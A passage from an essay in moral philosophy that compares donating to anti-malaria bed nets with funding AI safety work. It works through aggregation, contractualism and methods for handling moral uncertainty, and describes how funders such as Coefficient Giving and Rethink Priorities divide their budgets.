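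Many people who favour AI safety would reject that assumption. On Greaves and MacAskill's most cautious estimate of the future, safety work does about 5,500 times as much good per dollar as bed nets. A donor who accepts that estimate and shares Frick's mixed view might still choose AI safety.

In *Does longtermism depend on questionable forms of aggregation?*, Moreno (2022) uses a much stricter view, inspired by the philosophers John Taurek and Weyma Lübbe. Taurek imagined a supply of medicine that could save either five people or one man, David, who needs all of it. Each of the five would be better off if they got it, and David would be better off if he did, but Taurek denied that there is anyone for whom saving five is better than saving one. Lübbe thinks the fairest solution is to toss a coin, which gives each of the six a 50% chance of being saved.

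This view is hard to combine with the usual case for nets. Charity evaluators rank programmes by how many lives they save, but on this view a donor who could spend $1 million to save either 180 children or one other child would have to toss a coin. Moreno softens the view by pointing out that people who don't yet know which group they will be in might all agree to save the larger one, since this gives each of them a better chance of survival. But Moreno denies that people alive now could make such an agreement with future generations, because those alive now already know they would lose by it.

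Unlike Curran, Moreno starts with a reason to put future people first. There will be so many of them that they probably include both the person with the worst life of all and the person who could gain most from help. This advantage disappears once Moreno accounts for how unlikely today's donors are to reach such people.

Moreno also thinks both ways of judging claims matter. Suppose a rescuer can either lower the chance that a ship with 1,000 people aboard sinks by one in a thousand, or lower each person's chance of dying by the same amount among 1,000 people with a dangerous disease. Each option saves one person in expectation. But the rescuer has only a 0.1% chance of saving anyone on the ship, compared with a more than 60% chance of saving at least one of the sick.

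An AI catastrophe is like the ship. Moreno concludes that the best projects may be those that help people in the next few centuries, when many people will have strong claims and donors can still affect their lives with reasonable confidence. These projects could include work on extinction risk if it had a good enough chance of success. Moreno's view therefore supports present aid less than Curran's does.

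### Whether enormous stakes change the answer

To persuade people who reject consequentialism, Greaves and MacAskill argue that when an enormous amount of good is at stake, people ought to choose something close to the best option if it breaks no serious constraint and requires only a comparatively small personal sacrifice. Funding AI safety seems to meet both conditions for a donor who has already decided to give her money away, because it violates nobody's rights and costs her no more than buying bed nets.

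Moral rules should plausibly bend when the stakes are high. Kant thought it wrong to lie even to save a friend's life, and most people think he was mistaken. In wartime, people may have to give up comforts, and even time with their families, that they could normally insist on.

Heikkinen replies that these examples work because somebody has a strong individual claim. If a lie would save ten people from a murderer, each of them stands to lose far more than the person who hears the lie. Suppose instead that letting one person die would prevent every broken fingernail in the history of the universe. Anti-aggregationists would still save the person, however large the total harm from the broken fingernails, because they think it matters how the stakes are divided among people.

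Greaves and MacAskill anticipate this reply and argue that it would rule out too many duties. They mention a Briton deciding whether to fight in the Second World War, and people deciding whether to vote, join an important protest or reduce their carbon emissions. Each of these acts improves any other person's prospects only slightly, yet at least some of them are clearly duties. Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that none of these examples involves giving up the chance to save many identified people.

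Heikkinen thinks that difference is decisive. Partial aggregationists accept that small benefits can matter, but think they can't compete with a much stronger claim. A citizen may have a duty to vote, but if she finds someone dying while she is on her way to the polling station, she should stop and help.

The comparison with fingernails fits AI safety less well, because people who die in a catastrophe lose everything, although the chance of saving them is small. Heikkinen's answer therefore counts against AI safety only if a small chance of being saved from death gives someone as weak a claim as a broken fingernail does. Curran's Sacrifice Test supports this equivalence for an individual, but it is harder to believe for a government that could protect an entire city.

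### The price of refusing to add

Curran tests her own argument with a case about such a government. A volcano above a city of ten million people has a 0.05% chance of erupting and killing them all. An engineering project would protect them, saving 5,000 people in expectation, but the same money could instead cure Donald, who lives elsewhere and will otherwise die. The reasoning that favoured Arthur's ten patients implies that the government should cure Donald. Curran admits that this would be very hard to accept.

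She answers by looking at whole programmes of disaster prevention. No single project is likely to save anyone, but natural disasters are common enough that a government with many such projects can expect to save lives eventually. The government can justify the programme to Donald by pointing to those lives. AI safety work looks different, because humanity can go extinct only once and, on the earlier estimates, even $1 billion would be very unlikely to prevent extinction.

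But it is unclear what counts as one programme. A government could put AI safety, volcanoes and floods under a single department, and that department would almost certainly save some lives. It would be strange if this administrative decision made AI safety easier to justify. Without a principled way to group projects, Curran's reply can't justify the volcano project without also justifying AI safety.

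Other critics think partial aggregation fails when people make many choices. Suppose a doctor can spare one person a migraine or spare another a one-in-a-million chance of death. It seems reasonable to prevent the migraine. If she makes this choice ten million times, for different patients, she prevents ten million migraines but about ten people die. Yet partial aggregationists say that no number of migraines can outweigh one death. *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio* (Horton 2020) argues from risk that no adequate partially aggregative view is possible.

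Wu (2021), in *Aggregation and Reductio*, replies that Horton's problem doesn't depend on risk, since it also arises when every outcome is certain. Wu traces it to principles about how a person's choices over time must fit together, and argues that we have independent reasons to reject those principles. This may rescue the theory, but a foundation that makes hundreds of grants still has to know whether to justify each grant separately or all of them together.

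Partial aggregation can also produce circular priorities. Suppose a lost finger is relevant to paraplegia but not to death. Saving enough fingers then takes priority over preventing some cases of paraplegia, preventing those cases takes priority over saving one life, and saving the life takes priority over saving the fingers. Privitera (2017) argues in *Aggregate Relevant Claims in Rescue Cases?* that Voorhoeve's theory requires such cyclic choices and that his attempt to solve the resulting problems fails. When a doctor has all three options, Voorhoeve's rule still gives an answer. She should prevent the paraplegias, because the fingers are irrelevant beside a death. But if she were unable to save the life, she should save the fingers instead, which is odd because she doesn't save the life in either case.

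Combining groups creates a further problem. Ann would gain 60 years of life from treatment and Ben would gain 50, so a doctor who can treat only one of them should treat Ann. In a separate choice, the doctor should save a million people's fingers rather than prevent one case of paraplegia. Now suppose she must choose between helping Ann and the million people, and helping Ben and the person facing paraplegia. The fingers are irrelevant when Ben's life is at stake, but the paraplegia is still relevant when Ann's life is at stake. The doctor may therefore have to help Ben and the person facing paraplegia, although she should have helped neither of them in the separate choices.

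Horton considers such reversals fatal. *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma* defends partial aggregation by arguing that the reversals are unavoidable but not devastating. It accepts that it would be devastating if a losing group overtook a winning one after gaining fewer and weaker additional claims, but argues that a well-designed view can avoid this. Patrick Tomlin has raised related complaints about consistency, which Mann tries to answer in *The relevance view*.

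Strict anti-aggregationists and people who always add claims up both avoid the circle and the reversal. But the former have to save one life rather than prevent any number of paraplegias, and the latter have to leave Jones on the wires if enough people are watching. Curran finds it plausible both that the bystander must save the man on the railway line and that people are at least permitted to work to prevent catastrophes. She suspects that no consistent moral theory allows both.

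## How the comparison changes when living people face high AI risk

Curran's philanthropist could protect people from an AI catastrophe that had a one-in-a-million chance of happening. Some heads of AI companies put the chance of such a catastrophe at 10% or more. About one in 12 children in the Democratic Republic of the Congo die before the age of five, according to Coefficient Giving (2026), and GiveWell attributes 56% of those deaths to malaria. These figures imply that a newborn there has a nearly 5% chance of dying of malaria by that age, less than half the risk those executives assign to an AI catastrophe. If the executives are right, the harm in premise 7 is not remote, though a donor's chance of preventing it may still be small.

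### How high the risk would have to be

In their Rethink Priorities essay, Fischer and his collaborator concede that AI safety would come first if the risk to people already alive were high enough and could be reduced by enough. But they point out that people commonly assume a reduction of only 0.01 percentage points, which gives each person a small benefit. When they wrote in 2023, they also doubted that most people thought the risk was high enough, because experts disagreed widely and many gave low estimates.

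AI threatens living people if it could cause a catastrophe within a few years, and estimates of the risk are now often high. But Curran thinks the strength of people's claims depends on how much the work reduces the risk. To the objection that a one-in-a-million risk is unrealistically low, she therefore replies that their claims would be weak even if the risk were high.

Curran is right that cutting a person's risk from 20% to 19.99% does no more for them than cutting it from 0.01% to zero. But the starting risk limits how large the reduction can be, since a one-in-a-million risk can't fall by five percentage points. Curran also expects reductions to be small because people can't predictably control the very far future, but that reason doesn't apply to a catastrophe that might happen in five years.

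She accepts that people who face a high risk might deserve extra weight because their prospects are so poor. But this wouldn't favour AI safety over nets, because a Congolese child faces the same danger from AI as everyone else, plus the danger of malaria.

### Nets and AI work, person by person

Suppose $5,000 buys about 910 nets, each covering 1.8 people. The nets protect about 1,640 people and save one life, so each person's risk of death falls by about 0.06 percentage points. GiveWell's figures for its latest grant imply a similar reduction of about 0.08 points. Suppose also that $1 billion of AI work cuts the risk of extinction by 0.01 percentage points, which is between the two estimates used earlier. Then $5,000 of AI work reduces each person's risk by five in ten billion. Across eight billion people, that saves four lives in expectation.

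| Spent on each cause | People the nets protect | Lives the nets save | Fall in everyone's risk from AI work | Expected lives AI work saves | Strength of a claim to a net compared with a claim to AI work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 1,640 | 1 | 5 in 10 billion | 4 | 1.2 million times |
| $1 million | 328,000 | 200 | 1 in 10 million | 800 | 6,100 times |
| $1 billion | 328 million | 200,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 | 6 times |

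AI work saves four times as many people as nets at every level of spending, but the gap between individual claims shrinks from a factor of over a million to about six as spending rises. This is because additional AI safety funding protects the same people better, whereas buying more nets only increases the number of people protected.

At least one funder, Coefficient Giving, faces the choice in the bottom row. Its AI safety grants should exceed $1 billion in 2026, according to *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. It has also raised its 2026 budget for GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion.

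These calculations ignore diminishing returns. Giving What We Can's *Finishing the fight* put the Against Malaria Foundation's shortfall for 2026 at about $200 million, so an extra $1 billion for nets would probably have done less good per dollar. The figure for AI work is much less certain. A rough model in *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* implies that technical safety research costs between $1.8 million and $1.25 billion for each 0.01-point reduction. At $1.8 million, the two claims would be equally strong once each cause received about $11 million.

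The average benefit of a net understates the benefit to those with the strongest claims to aid, because malaria mostly kills small children and many of the people who sleep under nets are adults. GiveWell estimates that, in the areas its grant covers, malaria would kill about 0.88% of children under five each year without nets, and that a net cuts a child's risk by 24–56%. A year under a net therefore lowers a small child's risk of death by roughly 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points, which is 20 to 50 times the reduction that $1 billion of AI work would give any one person.

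Someone who accepts partial aggregation and judges claims ex ante has to ask whether everyone's claims to AI work are relevant at this scale. Under Curran's Sacrifice Test, they are relevant only if a person may refuse to take a one-in-10,000 risk of death to spare a stranger a risk six times as large. Plausibly he may, and then the claims to AI work can be added up and outweigh the claims to nets. It is much less clear that he may refuse if the stranger is a small child whose risk is 50 times as large.

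Nets still come first at $1 billion when judged ex post. They would almost certainly save a great many children, while the AI work would have a 9,999-in-10,000 chance of saving nobody.

### Donor, movement or policy

Suppose a government could cut the risk of extinction from 10% to 5% by enforcing strict rules on every AI developer. Each person's claim to this policy would be about 80 times as strong as the average claim to a bed net, and at least ten times as strong as a small child's claim to a year of sleeping under one. The policy would save 400 million people in expectation. Malaria kills around 600,000 people a year, so at that rate it would take more than 600 years to kill as many.

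A dying patient's claim to a cure would still be 20 times as strong as any one person's claim to the policy, so a strict anti-aggregationist might have to save the patient instead. Partial aggregationists can avoid this conclusion. Surely Harry may refuse to cross a road to save a choking child if he has a one-in-20 chance of being killed, so claims to a five-point reduction in risk are relevant, and eight billion of them together outweigh the patient's claim. They also outweigh it ex post, because each possible victim's complaint keeps a twentieth of its full strength.

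On the ex ante view, a donor with $1 million should buy bed nets, a funder with $1 billion may have to choose AI safety, and a government that can adopt an effective policy clearly should. The answer therefore depends on whether we judge claims by what one donor does, what a whole movement does, or the policy that everyone follows.

If each donor is judged separately, their duties can depend on how money is divided among them, even when the same people are in danger. A thousand donors with $1 million each should all buy nets, although a single funder with the same $1 billion might have to fund AI safety. A foundation could likewise change its duties just by dividing its budget into smaller grants. Judging donors separately still seems natural, because each decides only what to do with her own money.

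A donor could instead think of herself as part of a movement that spends billions, but most of that money will be spent whatever she does. If other funders will cut the risk by 0.01 points anyway, she can't use that reduction to justify withholding nets, because her own million adds only a thousandth as much.

Scanlon's theory gives some support to judging policies, because it tests principles, which apply to more than one person. Fischer and his collaborator set principles aside and compare claims directly. They say this does not weaken their argument, but it may here. If every donor and government had to satisfy the strongest individual claim first, perhaps nobody would work on AI safety, and everyone would face a much higher risk. Everyone, including the children who need nets, could object to that. Those children could also object to a principle that sent all the money to AI safety. A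 principle that nobody could reasonably reject would probably have governments and large funders do enough of both.

This works best for a government, which can carry out a whole policy. A donor can't assume that other people will follow the principle she prefers. She could pay for a campaign to persuade the government. Suppose $1 million raised the chance that the government adopts the policy by one in 10,000. The campaign would save 40,000 people in expectation, but the average claim to a net would still be about 120 times as strong as anyone's claim to the campaign.

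### Large problems and two missiles

Critics object that a society of contractualists couldn't coordinate on large problems. One climate scientist makes very little difference to any particular person, so every climate scientist might have to quit and earn money for nets. A contractualist could reply that nets would soon be fully funded. The recent grant for the Democratic Republic of the Congo will help supply all 26 provinces, ten of which would otherwise have had no funding for the next campaign. But once every family had nets, some patients would still need very expensive treatment. If curing one woman cost $1 billion, Americans could pay for it by giving up about $3 each, which is trivial compared with her life.

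A better reply is that people could reasonably reject a principle under which nobody works on climate change. This reply requires contractualists to judge policies, at least for problems that only a large group can solve.

Ex ante views face a further objection. Suppose one missile is about to kill Bob, who is alone in a field, and another is about to kill 1,000 of the billion people who live in large cities. Nobody knows which 1,000 will die, and we have time to shoot down only one missile. Each city dweller has a one-in-a-million chance of dying, so Bob's claim is a million times as strong as anyone else's. An ex ante contractualist should apparently save Bob, though almost everyone else would save the thousand.

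Curran's example of the cheap pill raised the same difficulty for an ex ante defence of nets, which also save people nobody can identify. The ex ante view can't be our only guide, but we might keep it as one of several, since it reflects the thought that we should protect the people we know to be most vulnerable.

To make the case more like AI risk, suppose the second missile has a one-in-20 chance of killing everyone on earth and will otherwise fall harmlessly into the sea. It would be absurd to save Bob from the first missile instead, even though shooting down the second will probably save nobody. If the chance were one in ten million, many people would save Bob, although shooting down the second missile would save 800 people in expectation. The five-point policy is like the one-in-20 case, and the donor's $1 million is like the one-in-ten-million case. It is hard to say where the answer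 changes between them.

### What governments should pay to protect living people

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that the United States should spend far more on preventing nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters, even if future generations don't matter. They propose measures that would cost less than $400 billion over a decade, which they think would lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. Since fewer than nine billion people are alive, each American's risk of death would fall by at least 0.055 percentage points, saving 181,500 American lives in expectation.

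Shulman and Thornley price the measures with the method American agencies use for road safety, which values a life by how much people will pay to reduce small risks to themselves. At $7 million a life, the lowest figure in the Department of Transportation's range, the measures are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting this by 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion, of which about $517 billion goes to Americans who are already alive.

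A contractualist can accept much of this without adding up different people's claims. On average, each American would pay about $1,200 and get protection worth about $1,960. If the tax were fair to poorer people, the government could justify the measures to each taxpayer by appealing to that person's own interests. Larger groups can justify spending more. Shulman and Thornley say that $1 trillion would be too much for the United States alone to pay for a 0.1-point reduction, but worthwhile for a coalition of countries that split the cost.

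It doesn't follow that donors should pay for such measures. Counting people in every country, a 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk saves at least five million lives in expectation, at up to $80,000 each. Nets save lives at about a fifteenth of that cost. Shulman and Thornley's best guess is a 0.5-point reduction, which lowers the cost to $16,000 per life, still about three times as much as nets. AI safety alone might save lives at a lower cost than the full set of measures, since it accounts for at most $10 billion of the total.

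Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, reaches a similar conclusion about governments. In most of the scenarios Jones considers, spending at least 1% of GDP a year on AI risk is justified without placing any value on future generations. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person. A commenter on the forum post *ai safety remains underfunded by more than 3 ooms* objects that charities can save a life in poor countries for about $5,000, which is 2,000 times less than $10 million. This is a good objection when deciding what donors should fund, because a donor who is free to help anyone has no reason to value an American's life at 2,000 times a Congolese child's. A government, however, may spend taxpayers' money on protecting taxpayers.

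### One answer for donors and another for developers

In *What's Wrong with Human Extinction?* (2017), Elizabeth Finneron-Burns argues that contractualists can object to extinction only because of the harm to existing people, who could suffer pain, early death or psychological trauma. Extinction would also prevent future people from being born, but like Kumar, she doesn't think anyone can complain of never existing. It would end civilisation and rational life too, but that loss is not in itself a harm to any particular person. On this view, extinction might wrong nobody if everyone freely chose not to have children and nobody suffered as a result. An AI catastrophe, by contrast, would kill billions of people who want to live.

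Everyone at risk from AI has a complaint against anyone who endangers them. Suppose an AI company raises each person's risk of death by one percentage point, while a donor's $1 million for AI safety would lower it by one in ten million. Each person's complaint against the company is then 100,000 times as strong as their claim to the donor's money. A contractualist can therefore consistently tell the donor to buy bed nets and tell the company that it can't justify the risk to the people exposed to it.

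## Weighing deontological views under moral uncertainty

A donor can follow the contractualist argument for nets and still doubt that contractualism is true. Perhaps only expected value matters, or perhaps stopping AI developers from breaking a moral constraint should come first. Being unsure which moral view is correct is called moral uncertainty, and more evidence about malaria or AI would not remove it.

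Some philosophers, such as Elizabeth Harman and Brian Weatherson, deny that a person's moral doubts affect what she ought to do. If morality in fact requires the donor to buy nets, they think she ought to buy them whatever she believes about ethics. Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, gives two cases that make this hard to accept. A man has a ticket to a game this afternoon but may have promised to help a friend paint her house at the same time. In one case, he can't remember whether he promised. In the other, he remembers agreeing while on a strong painkiller and doesn't know whether such a promise binds him. He seems to face the same problem in both cases, though his doubt is about the facts in the first and about morality in the second.

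Suppose the donor is choosing between a campaign to halt AI, safety work inside an AI company, and bed nets. She has 50% credence (degree of confidence) in a view that ranks options by expected value, 25% in a view with constraints, and 25% in contractualism. The table gives each option an invented score under each view.

| Option | Expected-value view (50%) | Constraint view (25%) | Contractualism (25%) | Average, weighted by credence | Average if the first view's scores are 1,000 times as large |
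|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign to halt AI | 80 | 100 | 20 | 70 | 40,030 |
| Safety work inside a company | 100 | −20 | 10 | 47.5 | 49,997.5 |
| Nets | 1 | 50 | 100 | 38 | 537.5 |

On this constraint view, company work counts as taking part in a wrong. The view also includes premise 3, that bystanders have special reason to stop wrongdoing, so it ranks the campaign above bed nets. Contractualism ranks bed nets first because the children who need them have the strongest claims.

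### Following the likeliest view

The simplest method is to follow whichever view the donor finds most plausible. She would then fund company safety work, because she has the most credence in the expected-value view, which scores that option 100. She wouldn't have to compare scores across views. But this method ignores constraints that belong only to other views, so she would disregard a one-in-four chance that the work is wrong, even though the campaign does nearly as well on the view she is following.

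The method's result also depends on how the donor divides up the views. In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) imagine someone with 90% credence in utilitarianism and 10% in egoism. If the 90% is spread evenly over ten versions of utilitarianism, each has 9%, so egoism becomes the favourite and this person has to act selfishly despite being 90% sure that it is wrong. Similarly, if the donor's expected-value view comes in three equally plausible versions, each has about 17%, and the other two views tie for first place.

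She could instead choose the option that is most likely to be permissible. The probabilities of the three versions would then be added together whenever they agreed. Suppose the constraint view forbids company work but permits the other two options. Company work and nets then each have a 50% chance of being permissible, while the campaign has only a 25% chance. This method ignores how much is at stake on each view, so the campaign comes last even though the expected-value view rates it almost as highly as company work. MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Why maximize expected choice-worthiness?*, argue against both methods.

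### Maximising expected choiceworthiness

The alternative they defend takes the stakes into account. An option's score on each view is its choiceworthiness, the strength of the reasons for choosing it on that view. The donor multiplies each score by her credence in the view and adds up the results. The campaign gets 0.5 × 80 + 0.25 × 100 + 0.25 × 20 = 70, more than either of the other two options. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) defends this method at book length for cases in which the views' scores are comparable. The method treats a constraint as a penalty whose weight depends on the donor's credence in it and on how serious the violation would be.

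There is no widely accepted way to compare scores across moral views, so it is unclear how many lives saved on the expected-value view would match one broken constraint on the other. The donor's answer depends on how the scores are scaled. If the expected-value view's scores were a little more than 3.25 times as large, company work would rank first. If contractualism's scores were a little more than 2.6 times as large, nets would rank first. Neither change would alter her moral beliefs or the order of options within each view.

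Tarsney (2018), in *Intertheoretic value comparison*, suggests looking for views that share enough principles to provide a common unit. For example, if the donor's constraint view and her expected-value view assign the same value to saving a life, she can measure both in lives. She then has to ask how many lives she would need to save to justify breaking the constraint. This works for moderate constraints, but contractualists who refuse to add up lives can't use the unit in the same way.

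A view that assigns very large stakes can also decide the ranking when the donor has little credence in it. Multiplying the expected-value view's scores by 1,000 makes company work win by almost 10,000 points. Company work would still win if the donor gave that view only a third of a percent of her credence and divided the rest equally between the other two. Philosophers call this problem fanaticism. Newberry and Ord give the example of a theory on which killing any insect is as bad as killing a person, which could dominate someone's decisions even if they thought it almost certainly false.

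A factor of 1,000 is not unusually large in this debate. Even on Greaves and MacAskill's most cautious estimate of the future, counting future people as well as the living makes AI safety work 12,500 times as valuable. A defender of expected choiceworthiness could say that this is the right result, since a sensible person also takes precautions against unlikely disasters. But a donor who finds contractualism as plausible as any other view may be surprised that it has no effect on what she does.

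### Absolute constraints

A constraint can outweigh all other views too. If breaking it is absolutely forbidden, the natural score for a violation is minus infinity. Someone with even 1% credence in an absolute constraint against company work would then have to reject that work, however many lives it might save. They would also have to reject almost every other option, because almost anything has some chance of breaking some constraint. If an act also has some chance of fulfilling an absolute duty, which scores plus infinity, the sum is undefined. Tarsney calls the resulting inability to choose "Pascalian paralysis".

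The donor could avoid this by giving violations a large finite penalty, as Lazar does. Tarsney thinks this gives up most of what was distinctive about constraints, and proposes a weaker rule for choosing under uncertainty, which is never to choose a stochastically dominated option. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of choiceworthiness, and more likely to reach some level.

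In the case of the promise, suppose the man would get 20 from the game and 5 from painting. Keeping a promise scores plus infinity and breaking one minus infinity. If there is a 50% chance that he made a binding promise, painting dominates:

- Both options have a 50% chance of scoring at least 20.
- Painting is certain to score at least 5, while the game has only a 50% chance of doing so.
- Only painting has any chance of scoring plus infinity.

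So he must paint. If the chance that the promise is binding were 49%, the game would have a 51% chance of scoring at least 20 and painting only a 49% chance, so the rule would no longer forbid the game. The limit above which he must paint is lower if he isn't sure that he would enjoy the game more. If his team has a one-in-three chance of losing, and a loss would make the game worse than painting, the limit falls to 40%.

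This gives believers in constraints a limit that isn't arbitrary. Catholic theologians held a similar view, called probabiliorism, long before modern philosophers did. But a limit near 50% seems far too lax for grave wrongs. For example, a judge should not punish a defendant who has a 49% chance of being innocent. Tarsney accepts this and presents the rule as a minimum that people can supplement with stricter rules. The donor's credence in the constraint view is only 25%, so the 50% limit would not by itself stop her from funding company work.

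Funders who make many grants face a version of the two-skiers puzzle. If two company grants each have an independent 40% chance of breaking a constraint, the chance that at least one does is 64%. Tarsney would judge each grant separately, because constraints apply to each choice individually. For example, a person may not tell a lie now even to avoid telling five later. On this view, a rescuer may shoot both skiers with a single bullet if he could also have shot them one at a time, but not if the single bullet is the only way to stop them. Tarsney admits that this is very counterintuitive. It would also mean that a funder may approve two grants together if she could have approved either alone, but must reject the same two grants if they are only available as a package.

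### Giving every view the same scale

Some moral views don't score options. A constraint view, for example, might only rank them or divide them into permitted and forbidden. *Normative uncertainty and social choice* (Tarsney 2019) discusses MacAskill's proposal to treat such views as voters and count their rankings. With three options, the one a view ranks first gets two points, the second gets one and the last gets none. Weighted by credence, the totals are 1.25 points for the campaign, 1 for company work and 0.75 for nets.

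Tarsney objects that the point system reintroduces scores indirectly. On the constraint view, company work is forbidden, while the campaign and nets are both allowed. Yet the point system makes the step from a forbidden option to an allowed one the same size as the step between two allowed ones.

When views do have scores, the donor can normalise them, or put them on the same scale. For example, each view's best option could count as 1 and its worst as 0. The campaign then averages 0.68, company work 0.50 and nets 0.40. Multiplying one view's scores by 1,000 makes no difference, because its best option still counts as 1. Newberry and Ord report that Cotton-Barratt and colleagues preferred to give each view's scores the same variance, a measure of how widely scores are spread. The campaign also ranks first under that method.

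But a normalised score depends on which other options are available. Suppose the donor could also fund work that makes AI more dangerous. This option scores −1,000 on both the expected-value and constraint views, but 10 on contractualism, because it adds so little to any one person's risk. The donor would never choose it, but including it changes what she should fund. It stretches the first two scales, which shrinks the differences between the original three options on those scales. Contractualism's scale stays the same, so its higher score for nets now has more influence. Nets rise to 0.94, ahead of the campaign at 0.77 and company work at 0.72.

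### Parliaments and bargains

Bostrom (2009), in *Moral uncertainty*, suggested imagining a parliament in which each view has delegates in proportion to one's credence in it. Bostrom called this a metaphor and didn't think it was exactly right. Newberry and Ord develop it into a procedure. The delegates bargain as though a lottery would decide the outcome, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes. Even a small party could win such a lottery, so a large one has reason to make a deal with it. After the bargaining, the option with the most votes wins, without a lottery. Real politicians would realize this in advance, but the delegates are imaginary, so we can assume they believe the lottery will happen.

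The donor's parliament has 50 delegates for expected value and 25 for each of the other views. If they can vote only on her three options, no trade of votes would benefit everyone who took part in it, so each party votes for its favourite and company work wins. Delegates may also propose new options, however. Suppose someone proposes safety research of little use to AI companies, which scores 95 on the expected-value view, 60 on the constraint view and 15 on contractualism. The first two parties both gain by voting for it:

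| Votes | Expected-value view | Constraint view | Contractualism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each party votes for its favourite | 70.25 | 27.5 | 35 |
| The first two parties vote for the research | 71.5 | 57.5 | 36.25 |

The table shows each view's expected result in the lottery. The research wins with 75 votes. Maximising expected choiceworthiness would still select the campaign, since the research averages only 66.25. Newberry and Ord think that method is generally poor at finding compromises. Suppose one option scores 100 on one view and 0 on another, a second option does the reverse, and a third scores 45 on both. No credences or exchange rate would put the third option first, though many people would see it as the fairest choice.

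The constraint view has influence in this parliament because its delegates will bargain hard to avoid company work. Raising one view's scores a thousandfold wouldn't give it extra delegates. But the constraint view has no veto, and a strict believer in constraints may think a prohibition shouldn't be negotiable.

The parliament's choices can also form a cycle. If the delegates were split equally among three rankings that differed from the donor's, the campaign could beat company work, company work could beat nets, and nets could beat the campaign. A parliament that handles each decision separately may even make a series of choices that is worse on every view than some other series. Handling every decision of a lifetime at once would remove the problem, but nobody could work out what the parliament would decide. Newberry and Ord see this problem as an almost unavoidable consequence of resisting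 fanaticism, citing Beckstead's result that every approach to uncertainty is too reckless, too timid or inconsistent across choices.

In *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024), Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt have moral views bargain without voting, using a solution from the mathematician John Nash. It selects the agreement that maximizes the product of each view's gains over having no agreement, with greater credence giving a view more bargaining power. They found this somewhat less prone to fanaticism than expected choiceworthiness. An earlier version of the paper still tentatively judged expected choiceworthiness the better method, but the published version leaves the question open. The result depends on what would happen without an agreement, which isn't obvious when the bargainers are all parts of one person, and on whether they bargain over one decision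 or many.

### Splitting the money

A donor can avoid most of these complications by dividing her money in proportion to her credences. She would give $500,000 of her $1 million to company safety work, $250,000 to the campaign and $250,000 to nets. The Happier Lives Institute's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* discusses a donor, J, whose two moral views disagree only about charity. One favours global health and the other future generations. If J has 60% credence in the first view, it seems natural for her to give 60% to global health. Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, explores a version that treats each view as an agent, which receives its share of a person's resources and can then bargain with the others.

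No view can swamp the others in this way, and the donor doesn't have to compare scores across views. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant write in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* that philanthropists already distribute billions of dollars by something like this method, though no existing theory of moral uncertainty supported it. They develop a bargaining theory partly to fill that gap.

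A proportional split is an odd way to treat a constraint, because half the donor's money pays for work that she thinks may be seriously wrong, while a quarter pays for a campaign to stop the company that does it. If each view's score rises in proportion to spending, she would do better on all three views by giving $750,000 to the safety research that companies can't use and the rest to nets. The delegates achieved the same gains by bargaining, so a sensible split has to allow trades between views.

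Splitting also looks reckless in some cases. Suppose two views are equally plausible. One drug scores 100 on the first view and −1,000 on the second, another has the reverse scores, and a third scores 90 on both. Splitting the budget equally between the first two drugs scores −450 on both views, so one should obviously buy the third. Kaczmarek and colleagues acknowledge that proportionality gives counterintuitive answers in some cases, and that it doesn't apply to choices between indivisible options, such as a researcher's choice of whether to join an AI company.

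### How funders do it

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, adopted "worldview diversification", which means putting substantial resources behind each worldview it finds highly plausible. Its reasons were practical as well as moral. The best grants in any field run out, and a funder that has worked in several fields can change direction more easily if it changes its mind. Coefficient Giving's 2026 budgets for GiveWell's recommendations and AI safety are similar in size, but that doesn't show that it considers the worldviews behind them equally likely, since it also takes into account how much funding each field can use.

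Rethink Priorities has built a software tool that lets donors run a moral parliament. Clatterbuck (2025) explains in *Navigating donation dilemmas* that users choose the delegates, and the tool scores each project by its size and by how far it promotes what each delegate values. They can then apply voting, Nash bargaining, expected choiceworthiness or the favourite-theory rule to the same delegates. An update in October 2025 let users enter their own projects and worldviews in a spreadsheet, and added ready-made parliaments for decisions such as choosing among global health charities.

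When Rethink Priorities modelled the effective altruism community, some methods of allocation favoured work on global catastrophic risks and others spread the money more widely. The team found it "really striking" how much the method mattered. Its essay *We should be more uncertain about cause prioritization based on philosophical arguments* suggests that the method may matter more than which ethical theories a person believes. This makes it hard for a formal method to settle the choice between bed nets and AI safety, because donors are at least as uncertain about which method to use as about which moral theory is right.

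Rethink Priorities (2026) launched a fund in May that divides donations among other grantmaking funds, which specialise in global health, animal welfare or catastrophic risks, including AI. It began with nine methods for combining worldviews. According to Rethink Priorities' *Methodology*, it now uses six, each of which allocates the whole budget in steps of $2 million. The final allocation is the average of the six results, weighted by the staff's credence in each method. The first round distributed more than $700,000 (Nenadov Webster, *Cross-Cause Fund*).

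When a reader asked whether giving any weight to effects more than 500 years away would let them dominate the fund's results, a staff member at Rethink Priorities said it could. The fund limits this problem, known as swamping, by using 14 worldviews, some of which give the far future no weight. Rethink Priorities' *Frequently asked questions* also gives three reasons for not putting everything into AI risk: many AI projects are speculative, other programmes help people now, and even slight aversion to risk favours a more varied portfolio.

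Constraints hardly appear in this model. Rethink Priorities acknowledges that its non-consequentialist worldviews are only proxies for what such theories would recommend, because the model has to give every option a single number. A donor who believes that paying for company safety work would make her complicit can lower that work's score, but she can't enter a prohibition. One commenter worried that the researchers' backgrounds leaned towards animal welfare and catastrophic risk, which could affect the many judgments the model requires. Marcus Davis, who runs Rethink Priorities, disputed this description and replied that the assumptions are public, so critics can point to the ones they think are wrong.

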